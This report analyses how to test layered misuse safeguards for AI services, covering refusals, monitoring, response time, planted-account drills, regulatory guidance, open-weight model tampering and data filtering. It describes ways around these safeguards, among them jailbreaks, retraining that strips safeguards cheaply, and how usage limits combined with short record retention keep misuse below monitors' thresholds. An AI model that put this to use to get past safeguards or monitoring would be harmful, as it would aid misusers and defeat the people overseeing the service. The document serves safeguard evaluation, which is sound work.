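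Identity checks and bans can depend on the same records. If the company recognises returning users by their identity documents, a good forgery gets a banned user past the check and makes the new account hard to link to the old one. Reviewers similarly depend on classifiers when they see only the cases the classifiers flag. A second reviewer then reduces mistakes about flagged cases but can't find anything the classifiers missed.

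The multiplication argument also requires that each layer could stop the misuse alone. Two classifiers meet this requirement if either can block a request. Monitoring and response don't, because each depends on the other. If monitors notice 90% of projects and the company acts in time on 90% of those, it stops 81% of projects, so the failure rate is 19% rather than the 1% found by multiplying the two 10% failure rates.

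Overlap between failures has the opposite effect in this situation. If the company would have responded too late to exactly the 10% of projects that the monitors miss, it stops the other 90%, so the total failure rate falls from 19% to 10%. An evaluator has to know whether either layer is enough on its own or both are necessary before deciding whether a correlation is harmful.

A company's own records are incomplete evidence about these layers because they leave out the projects that every layer missed. Suppose that classifiers detect 90 misusers in a year and outside tips identify 50, 45 of whom the classifiers also detected. The classifiers caught 90% of the people identified by tips. If they caught the same share of all misusers, there were 100 in total, and five escaped both. This calculation assumes that the classifiers and the tips miss people independently. If careful misusers tend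 to avoid both, more than five escaped, and the company can't tell from its records how many more.

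## Testing a layered design with one layer weakened or switched off

A company can partly fill this gap in its records by staging its own misuse projects. It then knows how many there were, including any that every layer missed. It can also repeat the exercise with one layer weakened to see how much the others depended on it.

### Four test designs

| Design | What the evaluator does | What the result shows |
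|---|---|---|
| Switch a layer off | Runs the same staged project with and without the layer | How much protection the company loses if that layer disappears and the others keep working |
| Weaken a layer by degrees | Makes the monitor less sensitive, or the response slower, in steps | How bad the layer can get before protection drops sharply |
| Assume a layer has failed | Gives testers a version without it, or sets its contribution to zero in a calculation | Whether the remaining layers are enough after a sudden failure |
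| Test the complete system | Leaves every layer on, including the human reviewers | Whether the layers work together as planned |

**Switching a layer off** is the simplest design, but it can change more than one thing. Removing the refusals also gives the monitors fewer suspicious requests to notice. In the earlier example, friction stretches a five-day project to 20 days, monitors have a 10% chance of noticing it each day, and the company needs four days to respond. Without the refusals, the project takes five days again, and the timing formula gives a 10% chance of stopping it. If the monitors' daily chance of noticing it also falls to 5%, the chance of stopping it is 5%.

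Conversely, switching off the monitoring can remove some of the friction. It would do so for OpenAI's Astra, which refuses more cyber requests from accounts that the company considers risky. An evaluator therefore has to measure the other layers again after each change.

**Weakening a layer by degrees** shows how much room for error the company has. In the 20-day example, slowing the response from four days to eight lowers the chance of stopping the project by about 10 percentage points. Three further four-day delays lower it by another 15, 23 and 34 points, which brings it to zero. Halving the monitors' daily detection rate instead lowers it by 25 points. This company can therefore tolerate a slightly slower response better than moderately worse monitoring, which wouldn't be clear from a test that only switched layers on or off.

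**Assuming that a layer has failed** is useful when nobody trusts the estimate of its strength. Clymer and colleagues simulate the failure of all the safeguards at once, and an evaluator can do the same for a single layer. For example, to test what happens after a universal jailbreak, the developer can give the red team a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so the team doesn't need to find a jailbreak first.

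Without friction, the company in the example has only a 10% chance of stopping the project. To raise that to 50%, it would need to respond within one day and have about a 16% chance of noticing the project each day. The company can work towards these targets without knowing when the next jailbreak will appear. The design has a limit, though, because no system passes if the evaluator assumes that every layer has failed.

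Testing the complete system is the only way to check the handovers between layers. A classifier may flag the right conversation and send it to a queue that nobody reads. The system in use may also differ from the one the company thinks it has, as Yang found when an older model was running in place of one of the judges. A complete test should use the released configuration and record which version of each layer responded. Researchers' attacks on whole pipelines of safeguards are another reason not to infer a system's strength from tests of its parts.

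A test of all the layers together may not show which one stopped the misuse. To address this, OpenAI let outside testers of Astra see which stage had blocked each attempt.

The time penalty that Clymer and colleagues use in place of real bans is a compromise between these designs. Testers can keep looking for jailbreaks when they would otherwise lose their accounts, which makes the results less volatile. This is a sensible way to measure how much effort evasion takes, but it doesn't measure response time. If testers learn immediately that they would have been banned, but a real ban would take four days, the test leaves out what a misuser could obtain in those four days.

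### What friction adds in each condition

The next table applies the timing formula, 1 − (1 − q)^(T − R), to the same example. Friction again stretches the project from five days to 20. A weak monitor has a 2% chance of detecting the project each day instead of 10%, and a slow response takes 15 days instead of four. The figures leave out anyone who gives up because of the extra effort.

| Monitoring and response | Chance of stopping the project without friction (5 days) | Chance with friction (20 days) | Added by friction |
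|---|---|---|---|
| Both work well | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Weak monitor | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Slow response | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weak monitor and slow response | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The friction is identical in every row, but it adds seven times as much when the other two layers work well as when both are weak. Statisticians call this an **interaction**, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Because the benefit of friction varies by row, a company that reports a single figure for it has to state which row the figure comes from.

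With a slow response, friction adds less than it does when everything works, but all of the remaining protection depends on it, because a company that needs 15 days to act can't stop a five-day project. With a weak monitor, friction raises the chance of stopping the project by 26 percentage points, compared with 71 in the first row, but it multiplies that chance by 14, compared with eight. A developer could use the ratio to make friction look most valuable where the system is performing badly, so the two columns of probabilities are more informative than either the difference or the ratio alone.

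If the evaluator instead starts with the working system and switches off one layer at a time, the chance of stopping the project falls from 0.81 to zero without monitoring, to zero without a response, and to 0.10 without friction. These losses add up to about 2.3, almost three times the protection the system provides. Each layer appears to account for most or all of the protection because the others can do little without it.

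Testing each layer on its own gives the opposite impression, making it look worthless. Friction alone doesn't stop anyone who persists, monitoring alone stops nobody because no one acts on the flags, and a response team without flags has nothing to respond to. Although both sets of results are correct, they don't fairly represent what the layers contribute.

The Shapley value divides the credit among the three layers by averaging each layer's contribution over all six orders in which a company could add them. Friction gets about 0.24 of the 0.81, and monitoring and response get about 0.29 each. These shares may help with dividing a budget, but they don't describe what would happen if any particular layer failed.

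The error is different for layers that can each block misuse alone. Suppose two classifiers catch the same 90% of harmful requests. Switching off either one changes nothing, so a company might conclude that it needs neither, but switching off both lets every harmful request through. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment had a milder version of this problem, because the strong guard model hid the small contribution of the other six safeguards.

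The evaluator can avoid both errors by testing every combination of settings, which statisticians call a full factorial design. Three layers with a good and a bad setting each give eight combinations, one for each probability in the table. With three settings each, there are 27. A company with seven safeguards that are each on or off has 128 combinations, which is probably too many to test with people, although automated tests could cover most of them.

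All combinations also matter when no layer fails outright. Suppose the company requires at least a 0.70 chance of stopping the project, and three things become slightly worse:

| Change | Chance of stopping the project |
|---|---|
| Daily chance of noticing falls from 10% to 8% | 0.74 |
| Friction stretches the project to 17 days instead of 20 | 0.75 |
| Response takes six days instead of four | 0.77 |
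| All three | 0.60 |

The design passes when each change is tested alone but clearly fails when the changes are combined. They can easily occur together. For example, an easier way around the refusals shortens the project and produces fewer suspicious attempts, while the flags from everyone trying it lengthen the review queue.

### Planted accounts and timed drills

These tables assume a daily chance of detection and a response time, which a company has to measure on its own staff and systems. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that developers periodically assess their misuse detection, including by red-teaming. It also advises them to consider drills for urgent, safety-critical misuse scenarios. The draft leaves the design of these exercises to the developer.

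One approach is to use **planted accounts**. The evaluator opens accounts that look ordinary to the reviewers and uses them for a staged project, with safe requests standing in for dangerous ones. The evaluator then records:

- when the account made its first suspicious request;
- when the monitors first raised a valid flag;
- when a person first read it;
- when the company took an action that interrupted the project;
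- how much of the project was complete by then;
- whether the company recognised a replacement account.

The first, second and fourth of these are dates that companies rarely give together in their published misuse cases. With a staged project, the company knows all three, so it can calculate the detection delay and the response time.

Testing the response layer requires different rules from ordinary red-teaming. NIST suggests removing obstacles for red teams, for instance by waiving the terms of service. That helps testers find weaknesses in a model, but the normal bans need to apply when the response layer is being tested. The reviewers also mustn't know which accounts the evaluator controls, or they may treat them with unusual care. A few senior staff do need to know, so that nobody reports a staged case to the police.

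To test a weaker monitor, the evaluator should route only the planted accounts through it, because weakening the monitoring of real users would create the risk that the test is supposed to measure.

Some published tests come close to this design. The red team that attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor tested detection across accounts, but not how quickly a company's staff would act. *The Violation State* could observe whether and how ChatGPT responded to the study's copyright violations, but not whether OpenAI had flagged anything. An evaluator inside the company, or one with access to its logs, could assess flagging and response separately.

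A small number of planted accounts gives only a rough estimate. If the company stops 16 of 20 staged projects, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94% (a 95% confidence interval). If it stops 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Testing eight combinations with 100 projects each would take 800 projects, each lasting up to 20 days.

A cheaper plan is to measure detection, response time and the effort evasion takes separately, calculate the result for all eight combinations, and then check two or three of them with complete staged projects. The combination of weak monitoring and weak response is a good one to check. If the measured result differs much from the calculated one, the layers probably affect each other in a way the formula leaves out.

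**Timed drills** test the response layer on its own. The evaluator places a convincing flag in the queue and measures how long the company takes to interrupt the account. A drill during working hours may be much too easy, so evaluators learn more by repeating it at night, during a holiday, and when the person with authority to restrict the service is unavailable.

The average response time in these drills can overstate the chance of stopping a project. Suppose the company responds to half of cases in one day and the other half in 15 days, an average of eight days. In the 20-day example, responding to every case in eight days would give a 0.72 chance of stopping the project, but the actual response times give only 0.64. Companies should therefore report the slow cases as well as the average.

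### Too few reviewers and too many flags

Drills with a normal workload don't show what happens under strain. In the earlier example, ten reviewers could handle 480 flags a day. Suppose 450 now arrive each day and two reviewers are absent for ten working days. The remaining eight can handle only 384 a day, so the backlog grows to 660 flags and a new flag waits more than a day. Once everyone returns, the team can clear only 30 flags of the backlog a day and needs another 22 working days to catch up.

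A surge in false flags can do more damage. If a faulty update doubles the number of flags for five days, the full team falls 2,100 flags behind. A new flag then waits about four days before anyone reads it. If the company already needed four days to act, the chance of stopping a 20-day project falls from 0.81 to about 0.7.

The company might shorten the queue by making the monitors less sensitive. If this halves the daily chance of noticing a real project, the chance of stopping it falls to 0.56 even with a four-day response, which is worse than leaving the backlog in place. Triage might avoid this trade-off by moving serious cases forward, if they can be recognised. A good overload test therefore records what staff do to cope, and includes harmful projects planted among the false flags to check whether reviewers still reach them.

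To test overload without risking delays to genuine cases, evaluators can replay old flags to a separate group of reviewers or simulate the queue using measured review times. Neither method shows exactly how tired staff behave after three weeks of overload, but both show how little spare capacity the team has.

### What official guidance requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed there would be about five to 15 such companies.

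Several of its requirements support tests like those described above. When a company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Its evaluations must test safeguards in proportion to how much the decision depends on them. They must also consider whether the safeguards work as planned and how likely their effectiveness is to change. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the company must give the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

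A company could meet that last requirement with the results of a layer-weakening test. For the service in the example, it could report that the chance of stopping a 20-day project falls below one half if the response takes more than 13 days or if the monitors' daily detection rate falls to 4%. A regulator could then ask for the current response time and detection rate. The chapter doesn't specify this level of detail, so the company could also give much vaguer conditions.

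The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when evaluators have drawn out as much of the model's capability as they can. This roughly compares all the layers with none of them. It can show that the safeguards together reduce risk, but not whether they would still do so if the monitor were weak or the response slow. The chapter's rules on model evaluations don't require tests of each layer or of every combination.

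Outside evaluators get some of the access they would need for such tests. With some exceptions, companies must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator can attack both and compare the results. The access includes the models' reasoning but not the company's review queue, so it is much more useful for testing refusals than response times.

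The European Commission is more specific about protecting models from theft and unauthorised access. The chapter calls for frequent red-teaming of network and physical security, tools that detect malicious activity, and a security team that responds in a "timely and effective manner". Companies could test the teams that handle misuse in much the same way, but the chapter's measures are for security rather than for abuse of ordinary accounts.

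NIST goes slightly further on comparing layers, suggesting in its draft that developers test a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a complete product. It says developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and should consider repeating the red-team exercise if they add new ones. It also suggests they consider a larger margin of safety when the risk is more severe or less certain. A developer that followed all of this would learn a lot about the effect of adding safeguards, but might never test what happens when one degrades.

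NIST recommends that companies document how they judge the effectiveness of their monitoring, and that they summarize their incident response process and who is responsible for it. Neither item has to include measured results, so a company could supply both without giving its detection rate or response time.

Commenting on an earlier draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argued that developers of the most capable models should prepare safety cases, partly because a safety case combines risk estimates, thresholds and safeguards in one analysis. It also requires a developer to explain why its measures are sufficient, as well as show that it carried them out. A safety case would be a natural place to present results for layers in combination.

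### What companies commit to and publish

At the end of 2025, companies' policies were generally vague about how strong their safeguards were. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published policies for managing severe risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with 0% for no mention of a practice and 100% for the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with Anthropic and OpenAI scoring highest.

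These are the results most relevant to layered safeguards:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds for misuse safeguards | No company above 10% |
| Evidence that misuse safeguards meet their thresholds | No company above 25% |
| Checking that safeguards of all kinds remain effective | Anthropic and OpenAI highest, at 43%; six companies at 10% or below |
| Outside replication of safeguard tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the other ten at 10% or below |

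Stelling and colleagues suggest a maximum jailbreak success rate of 1% as an example of a measurable threshold. A company that relies on friction would need a different kind of threshold, because a jailbreak that succeeds after 80 hours may be acceptable if the company usually closes the account after ten hours. The company could promise to stop at least 80% of staged 20-day projects in normal conditions, and at least half when the monitors are only half as sensitive. The service in the example would meet both targets, stopping 81% and 56% of the projects.

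OpenAI's policy scored highest for describing in words what its misuse safeguards should achieve. It sets separate targets for jailbreak resistance, monitoring of use, and trust-based access. These are sensible, but meeting each one wouldn't show how well the safeguards work together, as the example with three small changes illustrates.

Anthropic's policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a more strictly protected model was operating within the accepted level of risk, and to have a process for reviewing the model's performance. This is a good basis for repeated layer tests, because a company that sets its pass mark beforehand can't lower it after a bad result. But Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

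On the response layer, the chip maker NVIDIA stood out for committing to "regular safety drills" that stress-test its emergency plans. Anthropic committed to developing procedures for incidents, including restricting access to a model. Five of the 12 companies, among them Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, scored 10% or below for their escalation procedures. A promise to hold drills is less informative than a published response time, and NVIDIA's drills may concern emergencies quite different from account misuse.

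Outside audits may not fill the gap either. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The reviewer could confirm that a drill took place without judging whether the response was fast enough.

Stelling and colleagues looked only at these policies, not at system cards or research papers, and scored whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. A company could score badly despite thorough private tests, or score well while ignoring its own policy. The study gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on evaluation results it had promised. The scores are therefore evidence about what outsiders can hold companies to, and much weaker evidence about what the companies do.

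Some system cards already include parts of a layered comparison. The Astra tests described earlier include one on the model without its classifiers and others with the safeguards on. These tests used different attackers, requests and definitions of success, so the difference between their results doesn't show how much the classifiers contribute. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give the same testers the same requests with the classifiers on and off. To find out how much the resulting delay helps, it would also have to let some of those attempts run until its reviewers closed the accounts.

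## Deployments in which monitoring or response is missing

A model that anyone can download has no reviewers checking how it is used and no accounts to close. Other deployments lose only part of the monitoring or response. A service may delete its records for privacy, run on another company's computers, or refuse fewer requests from people it has vetted. A red team could measure the same delay in all of these deployments, but the delay would give a different amount of protection in each, depending on what monitoring and response remain.

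### Models that anyone can download

A model's **weights** are the numbers it learns during training. If a developer publishes them, the model is called an **open-weight model**, and people can run it on their own computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why most of the safeguards on a hosted service don't work for these models. The developer can't check users' identities or watch for misuse, and users can switch off any filters that come with the model.

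The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it either. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI, which hosts the model, restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

In the timing formula, the developer's daily chance of noticing a project is therefore zero, and so is its chance of interrupting one. A ten-week delay gives the developer no more opportunity to respond than a ten-hour delay. The delay can still deter people, even without monitoring.

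Casper and colleagues add that enough retraining can undo the safeguards in any model, so developers can only hope to make the retraining laborious. Safeguards inside an open-weight model can therefore only slow misuse, and they mainly slow the first person who removes them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can publish an altered model for ordinary users to download. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

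Suppose the first team needs 1,000 hours to remove the safeguards, and a hundred people then use the altered model. That averages ten hours per person, but everyone after the first team only has to download a file. The 1,000 hours are evidence of how soon an altered copy might appear, but they greatly overstate the effort that most misusers need.

Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms can take down altered models, which is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, though motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. The largest models also need a lot of computing power to run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

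### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Researchers measure how well an open-weight model resists tampering by retraining it and counting the steps (small updates to the weights) it withstands. Casper and colleagues found that designers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers test them. Most of these were defences that developers add after the original training.

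A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biology that could be relevant to weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects but did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand.

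Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The filtered models withstood this training, so restoring the missing knowledge would cost more, but $100 is a very low minimum for someone planning a serious attack. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether finding suitable training text would be a greater obstacle.

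Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence helped with this, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. They suggest that the model may add little when a user supplies the information, because someone who can search for it could also read it directly.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and an unfiltered model could have matched its performance on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, an unfiltered model would have needed about one-thirtieth.

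The 7,000 figure measures how little the model learned, not how hard it is to teach it the subject afterwards. Teaching the subject after the strictest token filtering required about 13 times as much retraining text as it did after a leading method of removing knowledge from a trained model. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as much as that method. A developer that used the 7,000 figure to describe how hard the filtering is to evade would greatly exaggerate the difficulty.

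Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the result from *Deep Ignorance*. They tested the same models and found that the filtered one lost most of its resistance when they set up the retraining differently. After 293 steps, the filtered and unfiltered models both answered about 69% of the retraining questions correctly. On new questions, the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. This suggests that the 10,000-step result depended partly on how the testers attacked. It doesn't establish that filtering is useless, since the test had three runs per condition and used far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues did.

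Such studies are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to standardise these by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity, and they cite a version that was ineffective in gpt-oss. It is also unclear how well filtering could work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

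### Before and after an open release

When there is no monitoring, a cautious developer can assume that a model's built-in friction will fail and ask whether it would still release the model. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained version still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

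This result is better evidence for a release decision than a count of retraining steps, because it doesn't depend on the safeguards lasting, but it applies to one model at one time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so a developer releasing one now can't rely on gpt-oss's result. Comparing each release with existing open-weight models is also risky. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases can add up to a large one. Apart from gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious retraining tests before release.

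Developers can still do some indirect monitoring after release. Tse and colleagues suggest that they study the misuse of similar hosted services, examine altered copies on public platforms and share warnings with one another. They accept that developers still can't see how people use the released model. Indirect monitoring can reveal a kind of misuse, and perhaps prompt a hosting platform to remove a file, but it rarely identifies a particular person in time to interrupt them.

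### Services that keep no records

A hosted service can promise not to keep its customers' messages. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, but it removes much of what monitors use. If the service runs on another company's cloud, the records may exist but be split between the two companies:

| What the monitor examines | If the service deletes messages after answering | If another company's cloud runs the model |
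|---|---|---|
| One message or answer | Still possible before deletion | Possible if the cloud company runs the check |
| A whole conversation | Possible only until the conversation ends | Possible if one company can read all of it |
| One account over time | Limited to whatever flags or counts the service keeps | Requires a stable identifier for each user |
| Several accounts together | Mostly lost | May require data from both companies |

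In Isak and Dressman's tests, described earlier, a monitor that judged each session separately found far fewer attacks than monitors that used a person's history. A service that keeps no records has much the same limitation as the first monitor, and its reviewers have nothing to read when they check a flag.

As a compromise, a service could delete the text of requests and keep only a count of each account's flags. Suppose the monitors wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, and the service automatically suspends any account with two flags. If ten million honest people each sent 100 requests, it would suspend about 46,000 of them, and without the text nobody could tell which suspensions were mistakes. The service could instead keep the text of flagged requests so that a reviewer could check them, and delete everything else, but customers would have to accept this exception to deletion.

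When a service keeps messages only briefly, slowing misuse can also make it harder to detect. Suppose a service deletes messages after three days and reviews an account when it finds ten suspicious requests in what remains. A misuser who sends 60 such requests evenly over five days leaves 36 in any full three-day period, which triggers a review. If a daily usage limit spreads the same requests over 20 days, no more than nine remain at any time, and the service never reviews the account. An evaluator should therefore test usage limits and retention periods together.

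### Models on another company's computers

When a developer sells access through a cloud company, the two have to agree on who responds to misuse. The cloud company may know who the customer is, while the developer knows more about the model's weaknesses. The customer may be a business with thousands of users, and perhaps only that business can identify the person behind a request. OpenAI's safety identifier partly solves this problem by letting OpenAI block one user of an app without blocking the rest.

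Every handover adds to the response time. Suppose the developer's monitors have a 10% chance each day of detecting a ten-day project. If the developer can close the account within a day, the chance of stopping the project is 61%. If the warning has to pass through the cloud company and its business customer, and the response takes four days in total, the chance falls to 47%, or to zero if the customer never acts on the warning.

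Repairs can be delayed in the same way. A developer may fix a weakness on its own service within a day, but the weakness remains elsewhere until every company hosting the model has installed the repair. A red team that tests only the developer's service would miss this delay. A useful test would access the model through the cloud company, using planted accounts, and record when each company received the warning.

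### Access for trusted users

A trusted-access tier deliberately removes some of the friction. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that refusals based only on a request's content will always stop some legitimate users and let some misusers through. It proposes sorting answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and checking whether the user has the credentials for the relevant category.

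In Wybitul's initial version, most uses require no verification. High-risk subjects require an institutional email address and confirmation from the institution, with a third party doing the checking. The system then responds in one of three ways:

- If an answer clearly belongs to a high-risk category, it refuses an unverified user and explains which verification they need.
- If the category is uncertain, it continues with the answer but keeps a more detailed log for later review.
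- If the user has the right credentials, it answers normally and keeps a log for audits.

Clearly harmful requests would still get a refusal. The proposal is conceptual and includes no test results. Wybitul acknowledges that it would reduce privacy, make access unequal and create friction through false positives. The second response also depends heavily on the layers behind it, since reviewing a log a week later won't stop anyone from using an answer they already have.

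OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity and the trusted-user programmes that Anthropic favours for advanced biology follow the same broad logic. A red team's figure for the public service has little bearing on a person inside such a tier, because their main obstacle was getting in. The monitors had no requests to examine during any time the person spent on that.

In the earlier example, a company with a 10% daily chance of noticing a 20-day project and a four-day response had a 0.81 probability of stopping it. If a trusted user faces no refusals, the project takes only five days. By the timing formula, the company would then need an 81% daily chance of noticing the project to have the same probability of stopping it. With a one-day response, it would need about 34%.

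This is easier to achieve with a small tier. Suppose the tier has 20,000 members and the company makes its monitors so sensitive that they wrongly flag 2% of honest members each day. That produces about 400 cases a day, which nine reviewers could read in a day if each case took ten minutes.

The reviewers can be less certain about what to conclude from those cases. A real virologist with harmful plans would pass the identity check and ask questions that look much like a colleague's. To show that a tier works, a company could publish how many approved accounts it later closed, how long each had been active, and how quickly it caught planted accounts that already had approval. The number of people who passed the check is much weaker evidence.

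### When misusers go elsewhere

All these figures describe one service, but misusers can switch to another model, as some users in Anthropic's published cases did. A safeguard can't delay a project by more than the extra time needed to do it another way.

Switching to another model can also reduce the chance that anyone notices the misuse. Suppose a person could finish the project in 12 days on an open-weight model with no monitoring. Friction on the hosted service stretches the project to 20 days, and monitoring there would stop 81% of those who stayed. But half of them switch, so it stops only about 41% of the original group. With less friction, the project might take 10 days on the hosted service. If nobody then had a reason to switch, the same monitoring would stop 47%.

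This example shows that friction can move misuse somewhere the company can neither see it nor respond to it. The example is illustrative and leaves out people who give up, so it isn't a general argument for weaker safeguards. It also assumes that misusers know how long each option would take.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models doesn't address the underlying weakness, because retraining can also remove safeguards from closed models whose developers offer it as a service. It cites an experiment that did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, for less than 20 cents. However, a company that offers retraining can inspect the data and close the customer's account, and nobody can do this once a model's weights are public.

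Restrictions can also affect defenders. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models benefit security teams because the teams can adapt them, run them on their own systems and respond faster without depending on a few companies. Waiting for approval may put a defender behind an attacker who has an unrestricted model. How much this matters depends on whether, and how quickly, the defender can get an equally good model through a trusted-access tier.

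### Using the delay to prepare

Delay can be valuable even when no company can identify or stop an individual misuser, if other people use the time to make the attack less likely to succeed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, makes this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI capabilities from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models.

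Toner agrees that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks that indefinite restriction would fail. Although the best models cost more to train each year, any particular level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. A policy that tries to contain a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, therefore has to cover more and more people and computers, which makes it more invasive and less effective.

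Toner instead proposes treating the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies would use it to make critical infrastructure more secure, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak detection. Toner offers these as examples rather than expert recommendations.

Toner and some advocates of nonproliferation partly agree about delay. Toner supports limited efforts to postpone the spread of a capability, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Toner also finds that some advocates, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether anyone will use that time well enough to justify the burden on legitimate users.

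A short delay in the spread of a dangerous capability is more useful when defences improve gradually, or when a major one is nearly ready. If hospitals are fixing vulnerable computer systems at a steady 5% a month, a two-month delay protects another 10% of them. But if a country needs 18 months to pass and enforce a rule on DNA screening, and the capability will spread in eight, the same delay achieves almost nothing through that rule.

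Z.AI's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model is a small example of how a developer can create such a period. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners examined the model first, more people then got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, the company could monitor use and change its plans. The partners' head start protects other people only if it leads to something lasting, such as a repaired system or a decision not to publish.

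There is little evidence that societies use such periods well. Bengio and colleagues report that most measures for making society more resilient to AI are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation, although some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature. Funding is also small. They cite UK government grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent huge damage.
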